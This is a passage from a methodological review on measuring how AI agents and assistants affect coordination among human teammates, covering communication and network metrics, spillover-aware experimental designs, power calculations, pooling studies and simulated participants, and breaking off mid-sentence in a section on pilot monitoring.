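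A machine that sends many messages can lower even the scores between people who answer each other as much as before. If the machine had split its reply into two messages, Tom's comment would have come three places after Lena's question, outside the window, and his responsivity to her would have been zero. Researchers can check for this by removing the machine's messages from the sequence and repeating the calculation.

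The machine can also raise these scores. Lena and Tom both mention the testers, whom the machine brought up, so some of the similarity between their messages may come from the machine. The swapped word lists that Riedl and colleagues used are one way to test for this. The software will also barely count a reply like "Yes, do it", which may settle a question but have little in common with it.

(Anyone who programs the method should also check which person is responding in each formula, because the order of the two changes between equations in the original paper.)

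Group Communication Analysis has three other measures that matter here:

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | A member's share of messages minus an equal share, 1/*k* | If *k* includes a talkative machine, people's scores fall even if they write as much as before |
| Newness | New content as a share of new and repeated content | People score lower if the machine mentions their idea first, and an irrelevant remark scores high |
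| Density | Amount of meaning per word | Courteous or careful explanations score low |

For example, if a message's new content has size 0.6 and its repeated content has size 0.8, its newness is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.43. In Choi's teams, the AI's participation was +0.07 and the students' was −0.03. Message counts are a better guide to whether the students held back. The students sent about 17 messages each, compared with 22 in all-human teams, but the evidence for that difference is borderline (p = 0.07).

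Dowell and colleagues showed that the roles they identified from their scores were related to how much students learned and how well groups performed, but they didn't check the scores against people's judgements of the same conversations. Before using the method in a workplace, researchers should read a sample of exchanges to see whether high-scoring messages really are responses.

Researchers can also track what people talk about. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) analysed 222 search-and-rescue missions that teams of three played in Minecraft. Teams had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser or none. Software sorted the teams' talk into eight patterns, based on its topics. Teams with each AI adviser moved between patterns significantly differently from teams without an adviser, while teams with the human adviser showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). However, the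 test treated 252 movements per adviser as independent, although they came from only 28 missions. The patterns also don't show who answered whom.

Teams without an adviser also showed the patterns associated with high scores in more missions. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams happened to be in that group. But they identified the patterns from talk during the missions, which the advisers could already have changed, so the patterns can't establish what the teams were like beforehand.

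Teams differ a lot, so it helps to know how the same people talked before the AI system was introduced. In *Collaboration Signatures*, Zhu, Mysore and Sarrafzadeh (2026) linked meetings at a large technology company into 6,065 continuing collaborations. They could identify which collaboration a meeting belonged to 4.5 times as often as by chance, using its agenda, language and turn-taking. They traced about two thirds of this distinctive style to the participants, so a change of members could be mistaken for an effect of the AI system.

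### Action

In games and physical work, people can coordinate without saying anything. Four measures capture much of this:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Handoffs | Items that one person puts down and another uses | People may swap items without getting anywhere |
| Waiting | Time when a person can't continue until a colleague acts | It falls if people stop depending on each other |
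| Duplicated work | Tasks that two people do when one would be enough | A second check can be useful |
| Follow-up rate | How often one person's action leads to another person's within a set time | The second person might have done the same thing anyway |

Biswas and colleagues define one action as depending on another when

$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

Here $\text{add}(a_j)$ is what player *j*'s action makes true, such as an onion being on the counter, and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is what must be true before player *i* can take a later action, such as picking it up. Counting only constructive occasions makes a big difference. When people played with one of the machines in a kitchen where cooperation was optional, games averaged 1.89 constructive occasions and 6.29 unproductive ones, so unproductive occasions would have made up more than three quarters of a simple count.

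They also counted offers that nobody took up. They treated any item left where someone else could use it as an offer, although the player may only have wanted free hands. In that kitchen, the four machines left between 70% and 98% of people's offers unused. Where neither player could finish a soup alone, they left 37% to 41% unused. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for two people playing alongside a machine. It would be worth having, because people who get used to a machine not taking up their offers may stop making offers to each other.

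A follow-up rate should be compared with how often the person does the same thing at other times. Suppose Raj fetches a dish within four steps 50% of the times Mia fills a pot, and in 30% of other four-step periods. The difference of 20 percentage points is a better estimate of how much he follows up on her work than the 50%. If he fetches a dish just as often after the machine fills a pot, he is probably responding to the pot rather than to Mia.

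Sheng and Paleja chose a window of four steps because it worked best for training simulated players, but people may need a longer one. Researchers could use practice games to choose the length, or report results for several lengths.

### A test with the released kitchen games

Researchers could use Sheng and Paleja's recordings to test whether machines affect how two people work together. Ten pairs each played with three machines in three kitchens. For every item one person put down within the other's reach, they could record whether the other person, the machine or nobody else picked it up, and whether it ended up in a served soup. The main measure would be the share of these items that the other person picked up and that ended up in a served soup.

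The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a pair gets the same score with two machines, and that every item someone else picked up went into a soup:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 440 | 440 |
| Items people put down within each other's reach | 50 | 50 |
| Picked up by the other person | 30 | 12 |
| Picked up by the machine | 10 | 30 |
| Picked up by nobody else | 10 | 8 |
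| Human-to-human follow-up rate | 60% | 24% |
| Follow-up rate including the machine | 80% | 84% |

With machine B, the team as a whole follows up slightly more often, but the people follow up on each other's work less than half as often. Neither the score nor a follow-up rate that includes the machine shows this drop.

The researcher would calculate the difference between machines for each pair, then count the pairs that changed in the same direction. With ten pairs, a simple sign test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if at least nine did (p = 0.02 for nine). Eight would not be enough (p = 0.11), so the recordings could reveal a large, consistent effect but would probably miss a small one. The researcher should compare machines only within each kitchen, because everyone played the kitchens in the same order and people's habits may have changed with practice.

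These recordings have other limits. Waiting is hard to measure because the game paused until everyone had chosen an action, so a count of steps leaves out thinking time. Sheng and Paleja banned talking but not gestures, so two people in the same room could have coordinated by pointing. A lower follow-up rate would not show that people were worse off, since the machine might have been closer to the counter.

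### Networks

In an office, researchers can use messages and meetings to map who deals with whom. Suppose a support team has five members. Cara exchanges messages with all four colleagues, Ana with Ben, and Dev with Eli. In a typical week, Ana and Ben exchange 20 messages and the other five pairs exchange eight each, half in each direction, which makes 60 in total.

The company then introduces a machine that routes questions. Ana and Ben now exchange 24 messages. Ben sends Cara three messages and Dev sends Eli three, but neither Cara nor Eli replies directly. Each of the five people also sends the machine nine messages and receives nine from it. All these numbers are invented.

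| | Before | After, people only | After, counting the machine as a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total messages | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Pairs in contact | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Average contacts per person | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Clustering | 0.60 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Reciprocity | 100% | 50% | 86% |
| Busiest pair's share of messages | 33% | 80% | 20% |

*Clustering* is the share of cases in which two members who deal with the same third member also deal with each other. *Reciprocity* is the share of links in which the receiver writes back. The last row is a simple measure of how much contact is concentrated on the strongest tie.

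The total number of messages has doubled, but people send each other half as many as before. Dev and Eli no longer have any direct contact with the other three. If the AI system is counted as a member, the team looks almost as well connected as before, and the team's messages seem less concentrated on one pair.

The map should also show direct messages, messages relayed by the machine and the machine's own answers separately. Otherwise, researchers may conclude that two people have stopped dealing with each other when they now do so through the machine. If the machine forwards Dev's question to Cara under his name and she answers him, the two have still dealt with each other, but they haven't if it answers from something Cara wrote last year.

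The number of contacts can also hide a change in how much people use them. Researchers at Microsoft studied what happened when the company's staff began working from home in 2020, a change that had nothing to do with AI. TechTarget reports that the study covered 61,182 employees in the United States. *The future of information work* gives these results for ties that linked separate groups and for weak ties, which are contacts with people someone deals with only occasionally:

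| Measure | Effect of remote work |
|---|---|
| Number of ties between groups | −9% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on those ties | −41% |
| Share of collaboration time spent on weak ties | −32% |

The change would have seemed small if measured by a count of ties. A brief from MIT IDE (2021) also notes that people spent less time on the remaining links between groups.

None of these changes is bad in itself. The Microsoft researchers pointed out that strong ties often make it easier for people to share information, while ties outside the group are more likely to bring in new information. Clustering can fall because people have met colleagues from elsewhere, as may have happened among Rizzo's Copilot users, or because they have lost contacts, as in the support team. In a group of five, losing a single tie lowers the average number of contacts by 0.4, so one person's holiday can be mistaken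 for a lasting change.

A network of contacts also leaves out the work itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a network reduces a meeting to pairs of people and doesn't record which earlier work the meeting continues. They used a language model to link each agenda item to earlier ones, and found that 58.7% of the items carried into a later meeting split into more than one item. Researchers could use similar links to check whether colleagues still pick up each other's unfinished work after an AI system starts assigning it.

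### Shared knowledge and relationships

People's thinking can change before their messages or actions do. Researchers can test for a shared mental model by asking each person separately what they would do in several situations and comparing the answers, instead of asking whether the team agrees. If two people choose the same first step in seven out of ten situations, their agreement is 70%. Both may still be wrong, so researchers should also compare the answers with what works.

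Transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, needs a similar test. Researchers can ask each person which colleague they would consult on each of ten subjects, then check whether the others name the same colleague and whether that colleague knows the subject. The question must ask for a person, because if "the machine" is an allowed answer, everyone may choose it for all ten subjects. The team would then show perfect agreement even if nobody knew which colleague could help.

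Questions about trust and belonging in a "team" that includes an AI system can hide a decline between the people in it. Suppose that on a five-point scale, people's trust in each other falls from 4 to 3, while their trust in the AI system rises from 3 to 5. Average trust in the team then rises from 3.5 to 4.

Some questions in Sheng and Paleja's questionnaire ask about human and AI teammates separately, but others ask about "team members" in general, including whether they help one another with problems. A drop in those general ratings would not show whether the people or the AI had become less helpful.

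Naming a particular colleague makes a question even clearer, as Chow and colleagues did with the imagined Sam. But the machine can still change the standard by which people judge their colleagues. A colleague who takes an hour to answer may seem unhelpful next to a machine that takes seconds, even if the colleague is as quick as ever. This is also a spillover, but in people's expectations rather than in how they treat each other. To tell the two apart, researchers need to compare the ratings with behaviour, such as how quickly colleagues reply.

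### Performance without the machine

A group can depend on a machine without any of these measures showing it. To test for this, researchers can give the group a new task to do without the machine. The task should need the same kinds of cooperation as the old one but have different answers, so that people can't just repeat the machine's earlier answers.

The group's score alone doesn't show whether coordination has changed, because individual skill matters too. If the task lets people's output add up, researchers can also test everyone alone. The following example is invented:

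| | Before using the machine | After a month with it |
|---|---|---|
| Soups each person serves alone | 4 | 5 |
| Total for two people working separately | 8 | 10 |
| Soups the pair serves together | 10 | 10 |
| Gain from working together | 2 | 0 |

Two people who cook together can do as well as before only because each has become a better cook, even though they no longer gain anything from working together. Researchers can detect this by subtracting what the two achieve separately from what they achieve as a pair. If nobody can finish the task alone, researchers instead need a comparable group that never had the AI system.

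A group's poor result after losing an AI system can also be temporary, because people may spend the first few minutes looking for the system or working out who should take over its part. Several rounds without it would show whether they recover.

### Choosing a few measures in advance

With this many measures, some will probably change by chance. Choi and colleagues compared 19, including 11 of the more than 100 word categories in their software. If a machine had no effect and the 19 measures were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 62%. Choi and colleagues adjusted their p-values to allow for this. Such corrections make real effects harder to detect, so starting with fewer measures is better.

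The choice of measures should depend on what people need each other for and how the machine might replace it. In the kitchen, a researcher worried that people will stop passing to each other could use the human-to-human follow-up rate as the main measure, and also measure trust in the human teammate and have people play a game without the machine. For an assistant in a team chat, the main measure could be the share of people's questions that a colleague answers. The researcher could also test whether people know who knows what, and observe the team for a day without the assistant. Before looking at the results, the researcher should write down the time window, which changes would count as harmful and how large they must be to matter. Other measures can help find unexpected effects, but a new study should then confirm them.

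At least one measure should stay out of the machine's training. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added their count of constructive occasions to the reward of three kinds of machine. The count rose and the task score stayed about the same. This is promising, but a count becomes a less reliable measure of coordination once machines are rewarded for it, as the handoff bonus showed.

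A single coordination score can rise or fall on the same data, depending on how much weight each part gets. Suppose a machine lowers the follow-up rate between people by 20 percentage points and raises their knowledge of who knows what by 15. With equal weights, the combined score falls by 2.5 points. If knowledge counts twice as much, the score rises by (2 × 15 − 20) / 3 = 3.3 points. Statistical methods can't determine the right weights, because those depend on whether the team has more to lose from missed handoffs today or from not knowing whom to ask next month.

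The same change can also mean opposite things in different teams. Dowell and colleagues note that people who understand each other well can communicate in fewer words, so a team whose members send each other half as many messages may have learned to work together smoothly, or may have stopped working together. An index that always counts fewer messages as a loss, or always as a gain, will misjudge one of these teams.

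## Study designs that isolate the machine's effect

Researchers can't observe the same team on the same day both with and without a machine, so they have to estimate the baseline from a comparison. This is unusually hard for coordination because how much one person writes to another depends on both people's tools.

### When a colleague's machine changes the result

A *potential outcome* is what a person would do under one particular way of handing out the machine. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data*, write it as

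$$y_i(z_i;\ z_{-i})$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if person *i* has the machine and 0 if not, and $z_{-i}$ lists the same for everyone else. Ordinary experiments assume that $z_{-i}$ makes no difference to person *i*. If it does, there is *interference*.

Take a private assistant that Lena, Tom or both could have. The numbers of messages per day are invented:

| Who has the assistant | Lena's messages to Tom | Tom's messages to Lena |
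|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| Only Lena | 16 | 14 |
| Only Tom | 14 | 16 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

When only Lena has the assistant, she asks Tom less, and Tom has fewer questions to answer. Three effects on Tom follow from the table:

- The *direct effect* is what his own assistant does while Lena's situation stays the same. It is 16 − 20 = −4 if she has no assistant and 8 − 14 = −6 if she has one.
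- The *spillover effect* is what Lena's assistant does to him when he has none, which is 14 − 20 = −6.
- The *total effect* is what happens when both of them get one, which is 8 − 20 = −12.

Now suppose a researcher gives the assistant only to Lena and compares her with Tom, who doesn't have it. Lena sends 16 messages and Tom sends 14, so the assistant seems to make people send two more. In fact it cut Lena's messages by four and Tom's by six. The comparison is misleading because the assistant also affects Tom, who was supposed to show what happens without it.

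Aronow and colleagues describe a study in Kenya in which researchers gave about $400 to half of the households in some villages. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 a month, their neighbours $188, and households in villages where nobody received money $217. Recipients were therefore $18 ahead of households in the villages without payments, and their neighbours were $29 behind. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours gives a gap of $47, which makes the benefit look larger than it was.

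The average change per household in a village that received money was therefore 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−29) = −5.5 dollars. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) calls this average the *overall effect* and notes that it depends on how researchers assigned the treatment. The Kenyan figure describes villages where half the households got money, and doesn't show what would happen if all of them did. Similarly, a trial that gives an assistant to half the people in an office can't show what happens once everyone has one.

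Ignoring interference can cause a large bias. Aronow and colleagues simulated a network of 400 people in which a treatment also benefited friends and friends of friends. An analysis that ignored this spillover underestimated the effect of treating everyone by 44% on average. Analyses that allowed for the spillover were much less biased but much noisier, so with only 400 people their typical error was slightly larger.

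A coordinating system usually reaches a whole team at once, so only the first and last rows of the table can occur. A study can then estimate the total effect but can't divide it into direct and spillover effects. The total effect is still useful, because the drop in messages between Lena and Tom is a change in how people deal with each other, whichever of them caused it.

### Separating the machine from the missing person

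Many laboratory experiments compare teams of three people with teams of two people and a machine, as the mountain rescue experiment did. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) used the same comparison and found that teams with an AI divided their words less evenly, although the number of turns did not differ significantly. In such a study, either adding the machine or removing a person could explain the result.

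Four kinds of group are enough to separate the effects of group size, the machine's presence, and its steering. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers measure the share of people's questions that another person answers. The share is 80% in groups of three people, 72% in groups of two, 66% when two people have a machine that doesn't steer, and 54% when two people have a machine that does.

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | What it identifies |
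|---|---|---|
| Two people, against three people | −8 | Losing the third person |
| Two people with a non-steering machine, against two people | −6 | Having a machine around at all |
| Two people with a steering machine, against two with a non-steering one | −12 | Steering |
| Two people with a steering machine, against two people | −18 | Adding this machine to a pair |
| Two people with a steering machine, against three people | −26 | Replacing a person with this machine |

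The usual experiment makes only the last comparison, and steering accounts for less than half of the 26-point difference. It could even show the wrong direction for steering's effect. If the groups with the steering machine had reached 70%, steering would have raised the share by four points, but the comparison with three people would still show a ten-point fall.

A company that wants to replace an employee with a machine needs the last comparison, and one that wants to add a machine to existing teams needs the fourth. Designers choosing between two versions of a machine need the third, which is the only one that provides evidence about their training objective.

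Published experiments usually include some of these conditions but not all. Yan and colleagues ran 572 groups but none with two people alone, so they couldn't measure the effect of losing a person. *The Cybernetic Teammate* varied the colleague and the AI independently, so it could compare what each adds, but its chatbot didn't steer anyone.

The group with the non-steering machine is the hardest to design, because its machine should match the steering machine in everything except steering. Aronow and colleagues describe an American voting experiment with this kind of comparison group. Canvassers knocked on doors and urged some households to vote and others to recycle. Both groups had a stranger at the door, so a difference in turnout had to come from the message. The appeal to vote raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among people who answered the door, and by about 6 points among housemates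 who didn't.

For a machine in a team chat, the equivalent of the recycling appeal would be a version that posts as often as the steering machine but makes only neutral remarks. If the steering machine works by speaking just when two people disagree, a neutral machine that speaks at the same moments will interrupt the same disagreements, so comparing the two would miss the effect of that timing. Researchers could instead replay the timing from a different team's session, which keeps the number of interruptions the same but makes them unrelated to what the team is discussing.

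Some experiments need fewer participants because every team works with every machine, as in Sheng and Paleja's study. This also keeps stable differences between teams from affecting the comparison. But if the first machine leaves people less inclined to help each other, they bring that habit to the second. Randomising the order spreads the problem evenly between the machines without removing it. Researchers who expect this carry-over should check whether the results hold when they analyse only the data from each team's first machine.

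### Taking the machine away

To measure carry-over directly, researchers can observe teams before they get the machine, while they use it and after it has gone. They also need a control group that never has the machine, observed at the same times. These numbers of messages per hour between people are invented:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the machine | 40 | 30 | 34 |
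| Control teams | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Effect of the machine | – | −10 | −6 |

Each effect is the change since the first period in teams given the machine, minus the change in control teams. The effect is (30 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −10 during use and (34 − 40) − (40 − 40) = −6 afterwards, so 60% of the drop remains after the machine is removed.

The control teams matter because people's habits change even without the machine. Suppose the controls had fallen from 40 to 38 and then to 36, perhaps because everyone was getting to know the task. The machine's effect would then be −8 during use and only −2 afterwards, and most of the apparent carry-over would have been due to practice.

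People need time to adjust after losing the machine, so researchers should measure several times over the following days or weeks to see whether the −6 shrinks. It also helps to fix the removal date in advance or choose it at random, because if a company withdraws the machine from teams where it has caused trouble, those teams would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) studied doctors whose patients could use a chatbot to prepare for a visit, and found that any effect on the doctors' practice disappeared once the experiment ended. It also tested for spillovers while the chatbot was still available, by looking for differences among visits in which the patient had no access to it. Seeing patients prepared by AI did not seem to change how doctors treated these other patients.

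The method would work well in offices, where researchers could look at how people treat colleagues who don't use the machine, but the result may not hold there. The doctors didn't use the chatbot, and a doctor and patient may not meet again for months after a visit. Colleagues who have stopped answering each other's questions have many more occasions to make that a habit.

Riedl and colleagues' customer service study recorded people's speech only after they had used a chatbot, the last of the three periods. Because people were randomly assigned to a warm or a formal chatbot, the study could still compare the effects of the two. But everyone used a chatbot, so it couldn't show how people would have talked without one.

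### Trials in workplaces

Companies rarely let researchers add and remove people, but they often introduce a machine gradually. That allows three designs, each of which depends on an assumption that researchers can partly check:

| Design | Assumption | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random which teams get the machine | The machine affects nobody outside those teams | Comparison teams that work closely with them change, and distant ones don't |
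| Vary the share of users from team to team | The share of colleagues with the machine matters, but not which colleagues they are | Teams with the same share differ, depending on whether the person everyone consults is a user |
| Introduce it in stages and use difference-in-differences | Without the machine, early and late teams would have changed by the same amount | Early and late teams were already drifting apart before the machine arrived |

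Randomising whole teams suits coordinating systems best, because the machine normally works with the whole team. But teams share projects and people, so the machine can also affect the teams used for comparison. In the Dash and Dine experiment, half of the loss after an AI joined fell on the all-human teams next to it. Randomising whole departments can reduce this problem, but a company has far fewer departments than teams, so the results are less precise.

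To vary the share of users, researchers first randomly assign each team a share, such as none, one fifth, three fifths or all of its members, and then randomly choose which members will be users. They measure the spillover effect by comparing non-users in teams that have some users with people in teams that have none. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes this design and warns that without some limit on who can affect whom, there are too many possible indirect effects to estimate any of them well.

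One such limit is the assumption that only the share of team members who have the machine matters. In a team of five with one user, this means that giving the machine to a newcomer affects the others as much as giving it to the colleague they all ask for help, which is often false. But *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) notes that researchers can't validly calculate the uncertainty of their estimates without adding an assumption of this kind. If they know who consults whom, they could give the machine to the person consulted most in half of the teams but not in the others, and compare the two groups.

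This design can reveal gains that users make at their colleagues' expense. Aronow and colleagues describe a French trial of job placement assistance that varied the share of job seekers helped in each city. The programme helped participants, but other job seekers in the same cities were less likely to find a stable job than those in cities without the programme, presumably because participants took jobs that the others would have got. A dispatch system that favours drivers with a new app could similarly leave less work for drivers without it.

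The share of members with access to the tool also has to differ enough between teams. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review, reports that in the Copilot trial at 66 firms, effects remained minimal even in teams where more coworkers had access, and suggests that bigger changes may need wider adoption. A trial can test that suggestion only if it includes some teams where nearly everyone has the tool. For a coordinating system, researchers could vary the share of members it assigns tasks to, or the share it is allowed to address.

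A rollout in stages is easier to negotiate because every team eventually gets the machine. Suppose the early teams' time with colleagues rises from 10 to 12 hours a week, while teams still waiting for the machine go from 9 to 10. The estimated effect is (12 − 10) − (10 − 9) = 1 hour. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the machine, even if they started at different levels.

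Interference can bias this estimate too. Suppose the waiting teams gained their extra hour because early teams were sending them AI-written drafts to check. The machine then added two hours in the early teams and one hour in the waiting teams, but the calculation would subtract the second effect from the first and give an estimate of one hour. Checking that the groups followed the same trend before the rollout wouldn't reveal this, because the drafts start arriving only once the rollout begins.

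*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) tried to rule out this problem when it compared the output of researchers who wrote with AI and researchers who didn't. It repeated the analysis after excluding comparison authors who had links to an AI-using writer before that writer started using AI. The estimated gain in output was about 20% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 81% in 2025. When it excluded comparison authors who had such a link at any time, the estimates were 25%, 51% and 88%.

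So contaminated comparisons did not produce the result. The stricter version's larger gains would be expected if contact with AI users had also raised their colleagues' output, but dropping well-connected authors changes the comparison in other ways too. The paper acknowledges that the exercise doesn't put an upper bound on the spillovers.

Researchers should also compare each team with teams still waiting for the machine, not with teams that got it earlier. If habits keep changing for a year after the machine arrives, the earlier teams make a poor baseline. If a company can tolerate the disruption, it could also withdraw the machine from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks during the rollout to test whether its effects persist without it.

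### How many teams a study needs

The sample size that matters is the number of teams, because teammates influence each other and three people in one team provide less information than three people in three teams. If the correlation between teammates' answers is 0.5, a team of three provides as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent people. Some measures, such as the share of questions that colleagues answer, have only one value per team.

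The calculation needs the size of the effect, *d*, in standard deviations of the teams' scores. It also needs two conventions: a 5% risk of a false alarm, which gives the value 1.96, and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which gives 0.84. The number of teams needed in each of two equal arms is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 teams per arm. With teams of three, that is 1,050 people.

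Turning the formula round gives the smallest effect that an existing study could reliably detect. For 16 teams in one arm and 17 in the other, as in the mountain rescue experiment, it is

$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{17}} = 0.98$$

A correction for small samples brings this to about one standard deviation. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, such a study would detect it only about one time in seven. The estimate would have to reach roughly 0.7 to be significant, so any significant result would be more than twice the true effect. Small studies are therefore likely to miss modest changes in coordination and to exaggerate those they detect.

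Other experiments can also reliably detect only fairly large effects. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) had 30 all-human groups, 33 with a supportive AI and 34 with a contrarian one, enough to detect differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between any two conditions. *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation* (2026) rightly analysed whole groups and excluded the AI's own turns. It found that groups with an AI managed their work jointly in a smaller share of episodes than all-human groups did. But its statistics imply only 24 groups. If these were evenly divided, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

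A large number of observations doesn't make up for a small number of teams. Riedl and colleagues correctly calculated the uncertainty by team in their analysis of the puzzle teams' vocabulary, because its 1,995 observations came from 20 teams.

Detecting carry-over requires a particularly large sample because it is usually smaller than the effect during use. Suppose the standard deviation between teams in the removal example is 20 messages an hour. The effect of −10 during use is then 0.5 standard deviations, and detecting it requires 63 teams per arm. The effect of −6 afterwards is 0.3 standard deviations, and detecting it requires 175 teams per arm. A study with 63 teams per arm would have only about a 39% chance of detecting the carry-over, and might well report that the effect had gone away.

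Measuring teams before they get the machine reduces the number of teams a study needs. If a team's earlier score has a correlation of 0.7 with its later one, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the variation between teams (0.7² = 0.49), so a study that needed 175 teams per arm now needs about 90. That is still more than most laboratories can recruit, so researchers look for cheaper ways to get more data, such as combining existing studies or simulating the participants.

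### Combining studies that share a label

Small studies can be combined only if they examined the same thing, and the word "team" doesn't reliably show that they did. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the full texts of 86 papers on human-AI teaming and recorded which people were involved and how they were related. The papers covered subjects ranging from one person taking advice from an AI to groups of peers, clinics and whole workplaces.

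Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 of the papers seemed to offer direct evidence about people working with AI. After reading the full texts, the researchers removed 36 of these from that group and added four others. In 27 of the 86 papers, the "team" was one person and one AI. Fourteen of those 27 still described their results in terms such as teamwork, collaboration or coordination, as did 20 of the 23 papers on groups of several people.

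In one medical study in the audit, endoscopists watched videos of lesions with and without an AI's advice. In another, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the second study can show whether staff speak up to each other or know which colleague knows what.

Mixing one-person studies with group studies inflates claims in two ways. It makes the evidence look more plentiful, because a review may cite ten studies of "team coordination" when only three had two people who could coordinate. It can also hide a bad result. Suppose seven one-person studies find that AI improves performance by 0.5 standard deviations, while three group studies find that it lowers performance by 0.1. The simple average is (7 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.32, and a reader would conclude that AI helps teams, although performance fell in the group studies.

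Shi and colleagues also found that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, though a single clause would be enough to do so. A group can't discuss a recommendation that only one person sees in the way it can discuss a shared one, so without this detail it is often impossible to tell whether two studies of coordination are comparable.

The audit can show that the problem exists, but its percentages don't measure how common it is across the field, because the researchers picked papers where confusion seemed most likely to matter. Categorizing the papers also took some judgement. Before settling disagreements, two coders agreed on the category of human relationship for 9 of 16 papers, and another pair agreed on 7 of 15.

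Using a language model to sort the papers by their abstracts is unreliable. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the titles and any abstracts they could retrieve, and ran each model twice. All four runs agreed on the type of team for 59 papers, but the full-text reading contradicted them on 20 of those. The models were especially likely to miss groups of several people, which are the papers that matter most for coordination between humans. The test doesn't show how well the models would have done with the full texts.

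### Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

Simulation would solve the problem this section began with, and it is cheap. A researcher can run the same simulated team with and without the machine, and so observe both potential outcomes. For *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which an AI agent analysed archaeological data, either alone or with one or two simulated people. They chose simulation because long sessions with real people are expensive, variable and hard to repeat under different conditions.

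The agent scored 0.71 alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one simulated colleague, and 0.63 with two. The larger teams exchanged more messages but often left useful advice out of the final answer. Three-member teams scored 0.13 higher when they first wrote down who knew what and who had to approve which steps.

These results suggest good experiments to run with people. They are weaker evidence about what people would do, because the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, played every member of every team. The simulated colleagues differed only in their instructions, with one told to concentrate on data analysis and the other on interpreting the question. Real colleagues differ in what they know, and some are tired, shy or annoyed with each other. Running more sessions gives a more precise estimate of the model's behaviour, but doesn't show whether people would behave the same way.

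Sheng and Paleja's kitchen experiments tested the same machines with simulated and real partners, so they allow a direct check of how well simulations predict results with people. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, the steering machine scored 16.5% higher than MEP with simulated partners like those it had trained with, close to its 15.9% gain with real people. But with partners played by GPT-5-mini, a language model instructed to act out different personalities, the gain was 106.8%.

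Tests with language-model partners also gave a misleading comparison of the two rival machines. Averaged over all the kitchens and personalities, those teams scored 158.6 with GAMMA and 133.7 with MEP, but real people did better with MEP in both of the combinations where the steering machine had a significant advantage. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, both kinds of simulation predicted a gain over MEP, but the study with real people found no significant gain, possibly because it had so few teams.

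These comparisons all concern scores, and predicting how two people will treat each other is probably harder. Carry-over is the hardest case, because a simulated person who starts every session afresh can't lose habits, and one who remembers earlier sessions will form them only in the ways its designers or its model allow. Simulated people also can't reveal an effect that depends on something they lack, such as embarrassment at asking a colleague a simple question.

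Simulation is still useful before a study with people. Researchers can use it to check whether their measures detect a drop in passing that they built into the simulation, to rule out machines that fail even with easy partners, and to choose the two or three conditions to test with real participants. They can also record the simulation's predictions about coordination between people before the human study begins. If several of those predictions turn out to be right, including some where the machine does harm, researchers would have more reason to trust the simulator for the next study.

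## Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards

A company considering a coordinating system has to decide whether to introduce it and, later, whether to keep it. In a hypothetical example, a customer support department has 200 people in 40 teams of five. Team leads currently assign the cases, and the company wants an AI agent to take over, with the objective of solving as many cases as possible. The agent will also post suggested answers in the team chats.

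### Choosing what must not get worse

Before trying the agent, the company should write down which interactions between people must not get worse. Staff should help choose them, because they know things that managers may not. For example, a newcomer may see the questions in a team chat as the only training available, even if a manager sees them as interruptions. Staff may also be glad to lose some interactions that the company values, such as a weekly meeting to divide up cases.

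Each item then needs a measure and a margin, which is the largest fall that people would accept in return for the agent's benefits. Suppose staff and managers agree on three:

| What people want to keep | Measure | Before the pilot | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues answer each other's questions | Share of questions in the team chat that a colleague answers within a day | 70% | 5 points |
| Several people can handle hard cases | Share of staff who solved at least three hard cases in the past month | 60% | 10 points |
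| People know whom to ask | Share of staff who can name a colleague who knows a given subject | 80% | 8 points |

A margin is easier to judge in everyday terms. If a team asks 40 questions a week, a five-point fall in the share answered means two more go unanswered. The company has to set the margins before it sees any results, because afterwards it could choose ones just wide enough for the agent to pass.

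For the pilot, the company gives the agent to 20 randomly chosen teams and leaves the other 20 without it. It measures all 40 teams for four weeks before the agent is introduced and for eight weeks while it is in use. It then switches the agent off for two weeks to see whether any changes persist and whether teams can still share out the work themselves. It should also divide incoming cases at random between the two groups, so that the agent can't improve its results by leaving awkward cases to the other teams.

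### Why "no significant harm" proves little

Suppose the company had tried the agent in only six teams and compared them with six others. The share of questions that colleagues answer falls by four points more in the teams with the agent. If the changes vary between teams with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of this difference is

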